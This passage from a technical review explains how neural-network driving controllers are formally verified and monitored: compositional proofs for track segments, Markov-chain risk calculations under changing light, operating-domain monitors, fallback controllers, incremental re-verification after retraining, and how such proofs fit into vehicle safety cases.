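Network size does not explain the difference between the highway and arterial results. The arterial networks have roughly seven to ten times as many neurons, but the bounds for fog got wider as the networks shrank in the experiments, so the larger networks should have had an advantage. The larger image does not explain it either, because the result for fog was still far outside the limit when the arterial was captured at the highway's resolution.

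Sixteen more four-condition networks were trained for the arterial, in two widths with eight random starting points each, to rule out an unlucky training run. These networks drove 83 laps under a stricter limit than the one in the results table, and no lap passed. Every network that reached the fog test failed it. Even the large teacher strayed about half a metre from the lane centre in fog, using 70 to 77% of the margin.

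They conclude that the road itself is the remaining explanation. Straight stretches make up 74 to 79% of the arterial and 51 to 56% of the highway. The tightest curves have a radius of 22 to 27 metres on the arterial and 45 to 63 metres on the highway.

The arterial has more straight road, so if geometry is the cause, it must be the tight corners. This is plausible because tighter corners need more steering. The arterial's tightest corner, with a radius of 22 metres, needs a steering angle of 7.8 degrees, while a 45-metre curve on the highway needs 3.8 degrees. If fog makes a network steer 15% too little, it is off by 1.2 degrees in the arterial corner, which exceeds the limit of 0.84 degrees, but by only 0.6 degrees on the highway.

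This explains why a car might leave its lane on the arterial, but not why the verifier could not certify the network. The verifier uses the average over the lap, in which the radius largely cancels out. A tight corner needs more steering, but for a shorter distance, and the turns of a single loop add up to 360 degrees however tight they are. Something else probably contributes to the wide bounds, such as what appears in the camera image beside and beyond the lane.

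The sixteen retrained networks are good evidence that the arterial is hard to drive in fog with this training method. They are weaker evidence about how the two roads compare, because the study has no matching series for the highway. The highway result rests on one network of each kind, but the four-condition network stayed within 11 centimetres of the lane centre in fog, so a network from a less lucky training run could drift much further and still stay in its lane.

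The "highway" and "arterial" maps also differ less than their labels suggest. CARLA describes the arterial's map as "Long many lane highways with many highway entrances and exits". A second page, CARLA's *Town 6*, describes it as a low-density town in a coniferous landscape, with four large parallel roads of four to six lanes. The car drove at 20 mph on both maps. The study therefore compares two large roads with different curves and surroundings, and it provides little evidence about narrow city streets.

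Because the two roads differ in many ways, comparing them can't establish which difference matters. To test the explanation, researchers could build a copy of the arterial with wider curves and change nothing else. They could also train a single network on both roads, which would remove the differences in network size, input image and teacher. If that network passed on the highway and failed on the arterial, the case that the road caused the failure would be much stronger.

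Even if curve radius fully explained the results, an engineer could not transfer a certificate to another road with similar curves, because each certificate covers only blends of pictures taken at particular positions on one road. A new road needs new pairs of pictures and a new calculation. Both are easy to produce in a simulator, where the calculation takes a few minutes per condition. Training a network that can drive the new road in fog may take much longer, as the 83 failed laps show.

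## What can be proved when conditions change during a drive?

On an ordinary trip, a car may go from a straight road into a bend, or from daylight into a tunnel. But the certificates of Ghalan and colleagues each cover one road and one kind of poor visibility, and the proofs for the laser-guided racing car cover seven seconds around one corner. Nobody can verify every possible trip separately, because even five kinds of road segment make almost ten million different trips of ten segments. Researchers therefore divide a drive into stretches, analyse each kind of stretch once, and show how to combine the results.

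### Joining segments of track

Ivanov, Jothimurugan and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Learning and Verification of Neural Network Controllers*, did this for the racing car, with the same equations of motion and 21 laser rays as before. They built tracks from straights, left and right 90-degree turns, and sharper 120-degree turns in both directions. The corridor is always 1.5 metres wide.

Each kind of segment $q$ has an entry region $E_q$ and an exit region $F_q$, which are sets of positions, headings and speeds. The proof has to establish two facts:

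- From every state in $E_q$, the car reaches $F_q$ within a time limit and never comes within 15 centimetres of a wall.
- Every state in $F_q$ lies in $E_{q'}$, for every kind of segment $q'$ that might come next.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The car starts in the entry region of some segment, so it safely reaches that segment's exit region. This exit region lies inside the next segment's entry region, whatever kind of segment comes next, so the same argument applies. On tracks of any length, with segments in any order, the car therefore stays safe and never gets stuck.

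Suitable regions are hard to guess. If an entry region is too large, it includes states from which the car crashes, and if it is too small, the car may enter a segment outside it. Ivanov and colleagues wrote a program that starts with small boxes and runs simulations. Whenever a simulated car enters or leaves a segment outside the current box, the program enlarges the box to include the car's state. The search fails if a box has to include a state that led to a crash. The simulations only produce candidate regions, and Verisig then has to prove that they work. The researchers needed three or four attempts, with different rewards in training, to get a controller that passed.

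The resulting entry region is only 8 centimetres wide and 24 centimetres long, near the middle of the corridor. The car must also point within a quarter of a degree of straight ahead and be travelling at its top speed of 2.4 m/s, so the proof does not cover starting from a standstill.

The published coordinates imply another restriction. A 90-degree turn segment begins 5 metres before the inner corner and ends 6.5 metres after it. The scanner's range is 5 metres, so the car cannot detect the next corner until it has entered that corner's segment. This allows a separate proof for each segment, but the segment lengths keep two such turns at least 11.5 metres apart, so the proof does not cover a quick left-right bend.

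### Recognising the next segment

The controller does not receive a map. Ivanov and colleagues trained one steering network for 90-degree right turns and another for 120-degree right turns, each with two layers of 64 neurons. For left turns, the program mirrors the scan and reverses the steering. On straights, it uses the 90-degree network, which keeps the car close to the middle.

Six smaller networks decide which steering network to use. Five each detect when the car has left one kind of segment, and the sixth identifies the new segment. They sometimes get it wrong. At the start of a sharp turn, for example, the corner may be out of range, so the scan looks the same as on a straight. The proof for each segment therefore covers the complete controller, including any wrong choices it makes.

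To limit the approximation error, Ivanov and colleagues cut the entry region of each turn into half-centimetre squares and ran a separate proof for each square. The table shows how much computation this took. A branch is a separate case that Verisig has to follow, for example when a ray might hit either of two walls.

| Segment | Separate proofs | Average branches per proof | Average hours per proof |
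|---|---|---|---|
| 90-degree right turn | 1,000 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| 90-degree left turn | 1,000 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| 120-degree right turn | 1,000 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 120-degree left turn | 1,000 | 14.6 | 11.4 |
| Straight, first part | 20 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Straight, repeating part | 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |

Verifying the turns took about 36,500 hours of computation in total, equivalent to 19 days on an 80-core machine with every core busy. Sharp turns take longer to verify because they have more open space, where rays can reach different walls, and because the car has to steer harder. A few of the proofs had more than 70 branches and took over 60 hours. Left turns needed their own proofs because the networks that recognise the segments do not treat left and right symmetrically.

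Most of this work comes from accounting for the controller's delay in reacting to a new segment. The controller acts ten times a second, so the car can be up to 24 centimetres into the segment before the controller reacts to it. When Ivanov and colleagues ignored this delay, a 90-degree right turn needed only 20 proofs and 44 hours in total, compared with 5,800 hours when they included it.

Straights can have any length, so Verisig cannot trace the car from one end to the other. But on a long straight the scan stays the same as the car moves forward, which allows a second induction. Ivanov and colleagues looked for a region to which the car returns after several steps, without straying too far in between. They allowed the car to leave the region because a car that points slightly to the right drifts right before the network steers it back. They proved that the car reaches this region from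 the entry region and returns every time it leaves. Together these proofs cover every straight above a minimum length.

All of this concerns the simulated car. The laser formula again leaves out the missing rays that caused crashes in the real corridor.

### A separate table of errors for each kind of light

Unlike the shape of a corridor, the effect of fading light on a camera network can't be written as a formula. Watson, Alur and colleagues took a statistical approach in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They built on work by Păsăreanu and colleagues, who had replaced the camera and the taxiing network TaxiNet with a table of measured error rates. Watson and colleagues divided the taxiway pictures into bright and dark groups and made a table for each.

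In the tables, TaxiNet classified the aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright pictures but only 53.87% of the dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet classified its heading correctly in 964 bright pictures and as left in 44. In the dark pictures, it classified the heading correctly in 499 and as left in 621.

Each table leads to a Markov chain, which is a model that moves between a finite number of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Here the states are the 15 combinations of five sideways bands and three directions, plus an error state. The aircraft enters the error state when it exceeds its limits of 8 metres and 35 degrees, and it stays there for good. In condition $e$, the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step is

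$$P_e(s, s') = \sum_y \alpha_e(y \mid s)\,\big[\,f(s, g(y)) = s'\,\big]$$

$\alpha_e(y \mid s)$ is the share of pictures from state $s$ for which the network gives the estimate $y$. The controller $g$ turns the estimate into a command, and $f$ gives the next state. The square bracket is 1 if its equation is true and 0 otherwise. The formula therefore sums the probabilities of all estimates that take the aircraft to $s'$.

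To get the probabilities for a stretch of $H$ steps in the same light, one multiplies the matrix $P_e$ by itself $H$ times. The result has the form

$$P_e^H = \begin{pmatrix} A & b \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For each starting state, a row of $A$ gives the probability of ending the stretch in each normal state, and the matching entry of $b$ gives the probability of failing during the stretch. Watson and colleagues call the pair $(A, b)$ the summary of the stretch. If the row $x$ lists the probabilities of the starting states, the aircraft fails during the stretch with probability $x \cdot b$.

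Two stretches in a row have the summary

$$(A_1 A_2,\ \ b_1 + A_1 b_2)$$

According to the second part, the aircraft fails either during the first stretch or during the second after surviving the first. Computing the summaries took 80 seconds for the aircraft and 361 seconds for a racing car. After that, any fixed sequence of conditions needs only a few multiplications of small matrices.

The next table gives the probability of failure over two stretches of 20 steps. Each column requires the start to be of a certain kind with a probability of at least 90%. For the other 10%, the calculation uses the worst possible state.

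| Light | On the centre line, pointing straight | Within 4.8 m of the centre line, any heading | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 | 0.099 | 0.215 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 | 0.371 | 0.452 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 | 0.570 | 0.455 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 | 0.694 | 0.613 |
| Pooled | 0.307 | 0.462 | 0.399 |

The order of the bright and dark stretches matters, as well as the amount of darkness. If the aircraft starts near the centre line with any heading, it fails with probability 0.371 when the bright stretch comes first and 0.570 when the dark stretch comes first. This is probably because good pictures at the start allow the controller to straighten the aircraft before the light fades.

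### Why pooling the pictures misleads

The last row uses a single table made from all the pictures. Its figure for a good start, 0.307, is ten times the figure for continuous bright light and just over half the figure for continuous darkness, so it is badly wrong for both.

A figure pooled over the whole collection depends on the proportion of dark pictures in it. TaxiNet's overall accuracy for heading was about 70%, which implies that around 57% of the pictures were dark. With mostly bright pictures, the same aircraft and network would have seemed much safer.

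Pooling also breaks up runs of errors. In reality, one dark picture usually follows another, but the pooled model draws a new picture from the whole collection at every step, as if the light could change from day to night and back within seconds.

Suppose a vehicle fails if its network gets two pictures in a row wrong, and the network gets 2% of bright pictures and 40% of dark pictures wrong. For any two consecutive pictures, the probability of failure is 0.04% in bright light and 16% in the dark, or about 8% on average if half the drives are dark. Pooling equal numbers of bright and dark pictures would give an error rate of 21%, and squaring that gives a failure probability of only 4.4%. In this example, pooling understates even the average risk and hides the difference between bright and dark conditions.

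### Four left turns and four right turns

Watson and colleagues applied the same method to a simulated racing car, varying the type of track segment instead of the light. The car moves one cell at a time on a grid of 15 by 17 positions and points in one of eight directions. At each step, the controller can turn the car by 45 degrees or keep its direction. A network with two layers of 128 neurons estimates the car's state from a scan of 21 rays. The car fails if it hits the edge of the track or needs more than 30 steps for a segment.

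With perfect estimates, the controller gets through every sequence of segments if the car starts pointing straight ahead. The network's errors lead to the following probabilities of failure. As before, the starts in each column have a probability of at least 90%.

| Segments | In the middle, pointing straight | Near the middle | On the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four left turns | 0.338 | 0.586 | 0.804 |
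| Four right turns | 0.069 | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Four straights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, two straights, right | 0.060 | 0.110 | 0.203 |
| Right, two straights, left | 0.514 | 0.522 | 0.513 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that the car may be acceptable to use on a clockwise loop but needs more work before it drives a counterclockwise one. They don't explain why left turns are so much harder. The grid treats left and right alike, so the difference probably comes from how the network happened to learn.

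The last row of the table is surprising. For a car that starts in the middle, pointing straight, one left turn after a right turn and two straights is riskier than four left turns in a row. The right turn and the straights can account for at most 0.06 of the 0.514 risk, because the same sequence ending in another right turn totals only 0.060. Presumably, the right turn leaves the car in a position that makes the left turn difficult, and the straights do not correct it. This would also explain why the starting position hardly affects the last row. The matrix $A$ captures this effect because it records where the car ends up, which a single risk figure per segment would not do.

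These numbers describe a very simplified car. Watson and colleagues advise treating the error probabilities cautiously. The real racing car can steer by any angle up to 15 degrees, whereas the modelled car changes direction in jumps of 45 degrees. The simulated scans were all taken near a standard point in each cell, so they leave out much of the space between those points. The aircraft model is also coarse. Its bands are 3.2 metres wide, so it uses the same error rates for an aircraft on the centre line and one 1.5 metres to the side.

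The racing model also assumes that the controller always receives the correct segment type, whereas Ivanov and colleagues included the networks that recognise the segment in their proof. If a real car misclassified a left turn as a straight, it would use the wrong steering rule, and the probabilities in the table don't account for this. The aircraft model doesn't need the assumption, because its controller works the same way in bright and dark conditions.

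### When nobody knows the order of conditions

The calculations so far require a fixed sequence of conditions, such as bright and then dark, but cloud cover changes unpredictably. Watson and colleagues therefore derived a rule that covers stretches in any order. It works like the induction over track segments, except that each stretch may have a small probability of failure.

The rule needs a condition $\varphi$ on the probabilities of the starting states, and a number $\varepsilon$. From any start that satisfies $\varphi$, the vehicle must fail during the next stretch with probability at most $\varepsilon$, and if it survives, its new state probabilities must satisfy $\varphi$ again. If this holds for every kind of stretch, the probability of failure over $k$ stretches is at most

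$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^k$$

The preprint explains the rule with an example that has two normal states and one kind of stretch:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 \\ 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A vehicle that starts in state 1 is still there at the end of the stretch with probability 0.6, has moved to state 2 with probability 0.2 and has failed with probability 0.2. The condition $\varphi$ is that neither state has a probability above 0.7.

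The probability of failure is $0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2$, which is highest when $x_1$ is as large as possible. For $x = (0.7, 0.3)$, it is $0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17$. The preprint's limit of 0.15 is a mistake, because it holds only if $x_1$ is at most 0.5.

The other half of the example is correct. From $(0.7, 0.3)$, the vehicle ends in the two states with probabilities 0.48 and 0.35. Dividing by the survival probability, 0.83, gives 0.58 and 0.42. From the opposite extreme, $(0.3, 0.7)$, the result is 0.37 and 0.63. All other permitted starts give values in between, so $\varphi$ holds again after each stretch.

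With $\varepsilon = 0.17$, a drive of four stretches fails with probability at most $1 - 0.83^4 \approx 0.53$. Multiplying out the matrices gives the exact worst case, 0.494. The printed value of 0.15 is a mistake and would give an unsound bound of 0.478, which is below that worst case.

The correct bound is somewhat too high because it assumes the worst permitted start for every stretch. The surviving vehicles actually spread over the two states, and their probability of failing in the next stretch soon settles at about 0.144.

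To find $\varphi$ for a real model, Watson and colleagues choose a value of $\varepsilon$ and take all starting states from which any single stretch fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. A solver then checks whether runs that survive a stretch always satisfy this condition again. If they don't, the researchers try a larger $\varepsilon$. The next table shows some values of $\varepsilon$ for which the check succeeded, and the resulting bounds.

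| Permitted stretches | $\varepsilon$ | Bound for 4 stretches | Bound for 100 stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, bright only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Aircraft, bright or dark | 0.306 | 0.77 | almost 1 |
| Car, straights only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Car, right turns and straights | 0.13 | 0.43 | almost 1 |
| Car, all three kinds | 0.74 | 0.995 | almost 1 |

Unless $\varepsilon$ is zero, the bound approaches 1 as the drive gets longer. With a limit of 1% per bright stretch, it reaches 63% after 100 stretches, which is only 2,000 steps. If the car may meet all three kinds of segment, the bound is useless after four segments. The 2021 proof does not weaken over time in this way, because it allows no failures in any segment.

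The starting condition can also be stricter than it looks. For two stretches in any light, the rule gives a bound of 0.52. The earlier table lists a probability of 0.551 for two dark stretches starting on the centre line, which exceeds that bound. Some of the starts in that column must therefore violate $\varphi$, even though the aircraft is correctly positioned with a probability of at least 90%.

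The rule also assumes that the light changes only between stretches, so each condition lasts for at least 20 steps. Engineers could use shorter stretches for light that changes faster, but a trip would then contain more of them. The light must also be one of the two kinds in the tables. Dusk would need its own table, and its error rates may not fall between those in the other two. Ghalan and colleagues found a steering network whose average deviation was larger in partial fog than in full fog. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes to future work.

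### Error rates from a finite number of pictures

All these results treat the measured error rates as exact. Splitting the pictures by condition makes this assumption riskier, because each table is then estimated from fewer pictures. The error rate of zero for straights also depends on this assumption, since a test without mistakes does not prove that the true rate is zero. One misread scan need not cause a crash, but a calculation that sets the rate to zero leaves out the effects of any misreading.

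*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) replaces each measured rate with a confidence interval. The model then includes every Markov chain whose probabilities lie within these intervals, and a model checker finds the one with the lowest probability of safety. This guarantees, with a stated confidence based on the data, that the system is safe with at least that probability.

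In the two-state example, suppose the true entries of $b$ could each be 0.02 higher than measured. The worst probability of failure in one stretch then rises from 0.17 to 0.19, and the bound for four stretches rises from 0.53 to 0.57. More pictures would tighten the intervals and the bound. Peper and colleagues tested their method on an artificial waypoint-following task and on the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car has to gain momentum to climb a hill, so their results don't show how wide the intervals would be for a camera on a road.

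Wider intervals do not solve persistent errors. If the lens is dirty, the network may make the same mistake for the whole drive. A table that mixes clean and dirty lenses is misleading for the same reason as one that mixes day and night. A separate table for dirty lenses would help, but only if engineers anticipate this condition and collect pictures of it.

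## What happens when the vehicle leaves the domain that was checked?

The proof for car-following assumes that the rear car's brakes deliver a guaranteed minimum deceleration. If the car drives onto ice and can't brake that hard, the theorem is still true but no longer applies, and the network goes on issuing commands as before. To stay safe, the vehicle has to detect the change in time and have a safer fallback. If the developers later want to add icy roads to the domain, they need to know how much of the old proof they can keep.

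### Conditions that the vehicle cannot measure

Some limits of a domain are easy to check during a drive. A car can compare its speed with a limit of 130 km/h, and the shield in the highway study tests whether the speeds and the distance lie inside the safe set.

Friction is harder to measure, because a car can find the limit of its grip only by reaching it. Braking gently at 1 m/s² shows that the friction coefficient is at least about 0.1, which is true of both dry asphalt and packed snow. To find out whether the road allows 4 m/s², the car has to brake that hard. In the highway example, the car can safely hold its speed at a distance of 85 metres on the dry road, but on the slippery road it needs 105 metres to brake safely. If it discovers that the road is slippery by braking at 85 metres, it is already outside its safe set.

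A monitor is a program that judges during the drive whether conditions are still acceptable. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) explain in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* that a monitor can use only data that the vehicle can reliably obtain, or estimates based on such data, because a real vehicle, unlike a simulator, does not have exact values for everything in its surroundings.

A doctoral thesis by Sun (2022), *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, estimates hidden conditions with a Bayesian network, which calculates their probability from observable evidence. Here the evidence includes how well the detected lane markings and landmarks match a detailed map. Suppose a vehicle is outside its domain on 5% of road stretches, and the markings disagree with the map on 60% of those stretches and on 2% of the others. After one disagreement, the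 probability that the vehicle is outside its domain is

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.6}{0.05 \times 0.6 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.61$$

An alarm raised after the first disagreement would be false almost four times in ten. Waiting for a second, independent disagreement raises the probability that the alarm is correct to 98%, but the vehicle keeps driving in the meantime.

Many monitors check for inputs that differ from the training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that success at this task can give a false impression of safety, and that engineers should judge a monitor by how well it discards wrong predictions. Unfamiliar inputs don't always cause wrong predictions. The clear-weather highway network of Ghalan and colleagues, for example, drove well in fog although it had never seen fog in training. A network's own confidence is also an unreliable warning,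 because a model can become less accurate in changed conditions while remaining just as confident (*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, 2024).

### Learning a monitor from simulation

Torfah and colleagues built monitors for TaxiNet, a neural network that uses camera images to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. They ran 500 simulations with random times of day, clouds, rain and starting positions. From each simulation they kept only data the aircraft could also obtain in operation. They left out the camera images and the network's estimates, because a monitor relying on them could fail together with the network.

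They then cut the recordings into short windows and labelled each one by what happened afterwards. A window counted as safe if, in at least eight of ten later time steps, the aircraft met its requirement to stay within 2.5 metres of the centre line. These ten steps began five steps after the window, to leave time to react to an alarm. From the labelled windows, an algorithm learned a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "Is it after noon?".

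The first monitor used only the weather, the time of day and the starting position. It raised alarms mostly in clear weather between noon and 6 p.m., when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in TaxiNet. The aircraft still left the runway near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centre line. Torfah and colleagues therefore built a second monitor that also tracked skid marks over the last ten steps. It raised an alarm after ten steps on a long patch of skid marks, and a backup controller steered the aircraft back to the centre.

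A learned monitor can miss a danger because nobody included the relevant attribute. It can also have too few examples. Even with coarse categories, time of day, clouds, rain and starting position have 3,072 combinations, and 500 simulations can cover at most 500 of them, so the decision tree has to generalise to the rest. The statistical guarantee is that, given enough simulations, the monitor will probably be right most of the time in conditions drawn in the same way as the simulated ones. This guarantee does not cover snow, because the simulations contained none.

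### False alarms and misses

A monitor makes two kinds of error. A miss can lead to a crash, while a false alarm interrupts the drive needlessly. Torfah and colleagues set up the training to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses. Suppose that 20 out of 100 windows with the same answers in the tree end badly. Raising no alarm for these windows gives 20 misses, and raising one gives 80 false alarms. If both errors count equally, the tree raises no alarm. If a miss counts ten times as much, the 20 misses count as 200, which is more than 80, so the tree raises an alarm. However, people start to ignore alarms if there are too many.

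Torfah and colleagues show example runs but give no error rates. In a bachelor's thesis, *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees*, Cluitmans (2025) used a variation of their method and measured how often alarms and collisions occur. In three simulated scenarios, a car has to avoid a parked car. The monitor receives the distance from each front corner of the car to the parked car, how fast these distances change, and the steering angle. If it predicts that the cars will collide one second later, it raises an alarm and the car brakes. Cluitmans ran 2,000 simulations in each of 50 rounds. After each round, he added the monitor's mistakes to the training data and trained a new decision tree.

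In the simplest scenario, the monitor also received information on whether the two cars were in the same lane, which determined whether they would collide. The tree therefore needed only one test, and no collisions occurred. In the second scenario, without this information, the share of runs with a collision fell to almost zero after about 20 rounds. In the third, the car pulled out of a parking space behind the parked car, and in some rounds the later trees raised an alarm in nearly every run. A car that brakes every time it tries to leave a parking space avoids collisions but is of no practical use. Cluitmans considers the earlier monitors in this scenario better overall.

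The second scenario also shows that decision trees can become too large for an engineer to read easily, which weakens their main advantage. The final tree had 213 nodes.

All the collisions in that scenario happened because the monitor failed to raise an alarm a full second ahead. Faster cars need more warning. A car travelling at speed $v$ that would hit a stationary obstacle in $d$ seconds is $vd$ metres from it. With deceleration $b$, the car needs $v^2/(2b)$ metres to stop, so it stops in time only if $v$ is at most $2bd$. If it brakes at 5 m/s², one second of warning is enough at speeds up to 10 m/s (36 km/h), but a car at 30 m/s needs three seconds.

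### Switching to a simpler controller

After an alarm, another controller has to take over from the network. The usual design, called the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller, a simpler controller that engineers have proved safe, and a decision module that switches between them. In the aircraft study, the monitor was the decision module, and the backup was only a mock controller that imitated a human pilot. The tests therefore showed that switching was useful but did not establish that the backup was safe.

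The switch has to happen while the backup can still keep the vehicle safe. On the highway, the backup is full braking, and the monitor replaces the network's command while the vehicle still has the required distance. The decision module should return control to the network once conditions are good again, because the simpler backup controller usually drives less well.

The backup also has an operating domain. Ice that invalidates the proof for the network also invalidates the proof for full braking. The backup may still be the best option, but it is no longer guaranteed to work. One remedy is to prove the backup safe over a much wider domain than the network, for instance by assuming weaker braking, and to switch to it early enough for that braking to suffice. The vehicle must then keep longer distances even on dry roads.

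### Computing the reachable set on board

A car can compute where it and the surrounding traffic could be during the next second and reject any command that might lead to a collision, instead of relying on a learned alarm. This check uses the actual situation, so engineers do not have to foresee every arrangement of cars, but it is hard to compute quickly enough.

In *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator*, Fan, He and colleagues (2025) trained a network to do this calculation. The network takes a range for each of six state variables (two position coordinates, heading, forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn) and for acceleration and steering, and outputs the range of each state variable one step later. They used the verification tool NNV to produce a million training examples.

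NNV took 10.3 seconds per step, and the network took 0.1 seconds. Looking one second ahead appears to require five steps, which would take NNV about 51 seconds and the network half a second. A car at 8 m/s, the highest starting speed in the tests, travels 4 metres in that half second.

To measure accuracy, Fan and colleagues compared the network's and NNV's estimates of the area where the car might be. The network's area covered 98.6% of NNV's after one step and 95.1% after five. Very little of it lay outside NNV's, so the network was hardly more cautious. In 100 tests with one car and 100 with two, the network and NNV always gave the same answer on whether the situation was safe. By the statistical rule of three, their answers could still differ in up to 1.5% of such cases.

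The calculation is no longer sound, because the computed set may leave out reachable states. If the missing 5% lies along one side of an area 1 metre wide, the computed edge is 5 centimetres too far in. NNV's set is larger than the true one, so the network's set may still contain every state the car can reach, but nobody has proved that it does. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this can occasionally lead to a wrong verdict. Engineers could enlarge each range by a margin based on past errors, as Geng and colleagues did for perception. The enlarged ranges would then be correct only with some probability, and only in situations like those in which the engineers measured the errors.

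The learned calculation also has an operating domain, because every vehicle in the training data has a mass of 1,500 kilograms and the same tyre properties. A heavily loaded car or a wet road can therefore invalidate the on-board check when it is most needed.

When the check rejects a command, the simulated car brakes at 3 m/s² with its wheels straight. Stopping from 8 m/s takes 2.7 seconds, but the check covers only the next second, so it does not establish that stopping is safe. The highway distance test avoids this gap by allowing a command only if braking will still be safe afterwards.

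### Enlarging the domain

Developers who find new conditions on the road will want to extend the proof to cover them. *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) describes when developers can do this without starting again. Bound propagation produces a range for every neuron, and the old proof shows that the final output is safe whenever the neurons in any one layer all stay within their ranges. If the new inputs keep the neurons in some layer within the old ranges, the rest of the old proof still applies.

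Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and these neurons in its first two layers:

$$\begin{aligned} n_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2), \quad n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2), \quad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \\ n_4 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2n_1 + 2n_2 - n_3) \end{aligned}$$

In the old proof, both inputs lie between −1 and 1. Then $n_1$ and $n_2$ are at most 3 and $n_3$ is at least 0, so the interval calculation gives an upper limit of 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12 for $n_4$. If the developers raise the upper limit of both inputs to 1.1, the same calculation gives 12.4, which exceeds the old limit.

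But $n_1$ and $n_2$ cannot both be large. $n_1$ reaches 3.1 at $x_1 = 1.1$, $x_2 = -1$, and $n_2$ reaches 3.1 at $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = 1.1$, where $n_1$ and $n_3$ are 0. An exact solver finds that $n_4$ never exceeds 2 × 3.1 = 6.2, which is far below 12. If the other neurons in the layer also stay within their old ranges, the old proof covers the larger domain. For this neuron, the upper limit of the inputs could rise to 4. The exact check takes little computation because it involves only two layers of the network.

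Cheng and Yan also describe a cruder test that uses a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the constant is 100 and every new input lies within 0.02 of an old one. The output can then change by at most 2. If it was proved to lie between 1 and 8 for the old inputs, it must lie between −1 and 10 for the new ones, which is acceptable if the permitted range is −10 to 10. If any new input were more than 0.02 from every old one, the test would fail, even if the network were safe.

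Researchers tried the layer method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track by camera. Existing tools could not handle the whole network, so the researchers verified only the layers after the image-processing layers. The domain was a range for each number entering the verified layers, taken from recorded images and widened by a margin. During new drives, a monitor checked for numbers outside their ranges, and the researchers enlarged the ranges to include them. The monitor detects every input the proof does not cover, because it checks the same ranges the proof assumes. But these ranges do not translate directly into weather or light conditions, and the proof limits only the network's output, not where the car goes.

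In four cases, rechecking the enlarged domain took between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original time.

A proof for all speeds up to 130 km/h also covers speeds up to 100 km/h, so narrowing a domain that has already been verified requires no new proof. If a proof fails and the developers then narrow the domain, they can reuse part of the unsuccessful search. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) modified the solver Marabou to record the combinations of active and inactive neurons that it had ruled out. These combinations remain impossible for any subset of the original inputs, and reusing them made a series of related checks up to 1.9 times as fast.

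Records of impossible neuron states are not valid for a larger set of inputs. In the two-neuron controller with the command $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the first neuron is always active while $x$ lies between −1 and 1. If the range grows to include −2, that neuron can be inactive, and a solver that relied on the old record might overlook a counterexample.

### Retraining the network

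Retraining changes the weights, so every layer needs a new check. Cheng and Yan test whether each retrained layer still maps its old input range into its old output range. The tests are independent, so they can run at the same time.

Testing one layer at a time leaves little room for the weights to change. If retraining raises the two weights of 2 in the formula for $n_4$ to 2.1 and the inputs stay between −1 and 1, then with $n_1$ and $n_2$ at 3 the limit rises to 12.6. This is outside the old range, so the test fails. An exact check of both layers together gives a maximum of only 6.3, so the old range still holds. If a layer does exceed its old range, the developers can use the larger range to recompute the ranges of later layers until one fits within its old range. If none does, they have to verify the whole network again.

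For the small car, rechecking after slight retraining took 4% to 38% as long as the original check. These figures count only the slowest of the parallel tests. The image-processing part stayed fixed during retraining. Retraining it too would also have changed the domain of the proof.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) reuses the case splits from the old network's proof. Splits that worked well for the old network are often a good starting point for the new one, but the verifier still has to check every case.

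A learned monitor also needs updating when the network is retrained, because it predicts the failures of a particular network. After researchers retrained TaxiNet on afternoon images, shadows no longer caused errors, but the old monitor would have kept raising alarms on sunny afternoons.

The methods of Cheng and Yan assume that the permitted outputs stay the same, but a new domain often changes them. In the highway example, at a distance of 100 metres, the network is permitted to hold its speed on the dry road but not on the slippery one. Although the network and its inputs are the same in both cases, the old proof only shows that this choice is safe on the dry road. The developers have to derive the new distances and check the network against them.

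## How much do these proofs add to the case for putting a vehicle on the road?

Developers usually argue that a self-driving vehicle is safe enough by writing a safety case. According to HORIBA MIRA (2023), a British vehicle engineering company, a safety case contains evidence from analysis, testing and safety management, plus a structured argument that this evidence is complete enough to support the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe. The company proposes that the manufacturer submit one report on the driving system and the operator submit another on its deployment.

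A proof about a network can support one branch of such an argument. Take the claim that a car never hits the vehicle ahead in its lane. An engineer could divide it into four smaller claims:

- The network picks a permitted action in every state of the safe set.
- The brakes deliver at least the deceleration that the theorem assumes.
- The sensors measure distance and speed accurately enough.
- The computer in the car runs the same network that the verifier checked.

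A verifier can establish only the first claim. The others need brake tests, sensor measurements and software checks, and if any of these claims is false, the theorem does not apply to the car. Ghalan and colleagues describe their certificates as one possible part of a safety case, not a substitute for it.

### What the standards require

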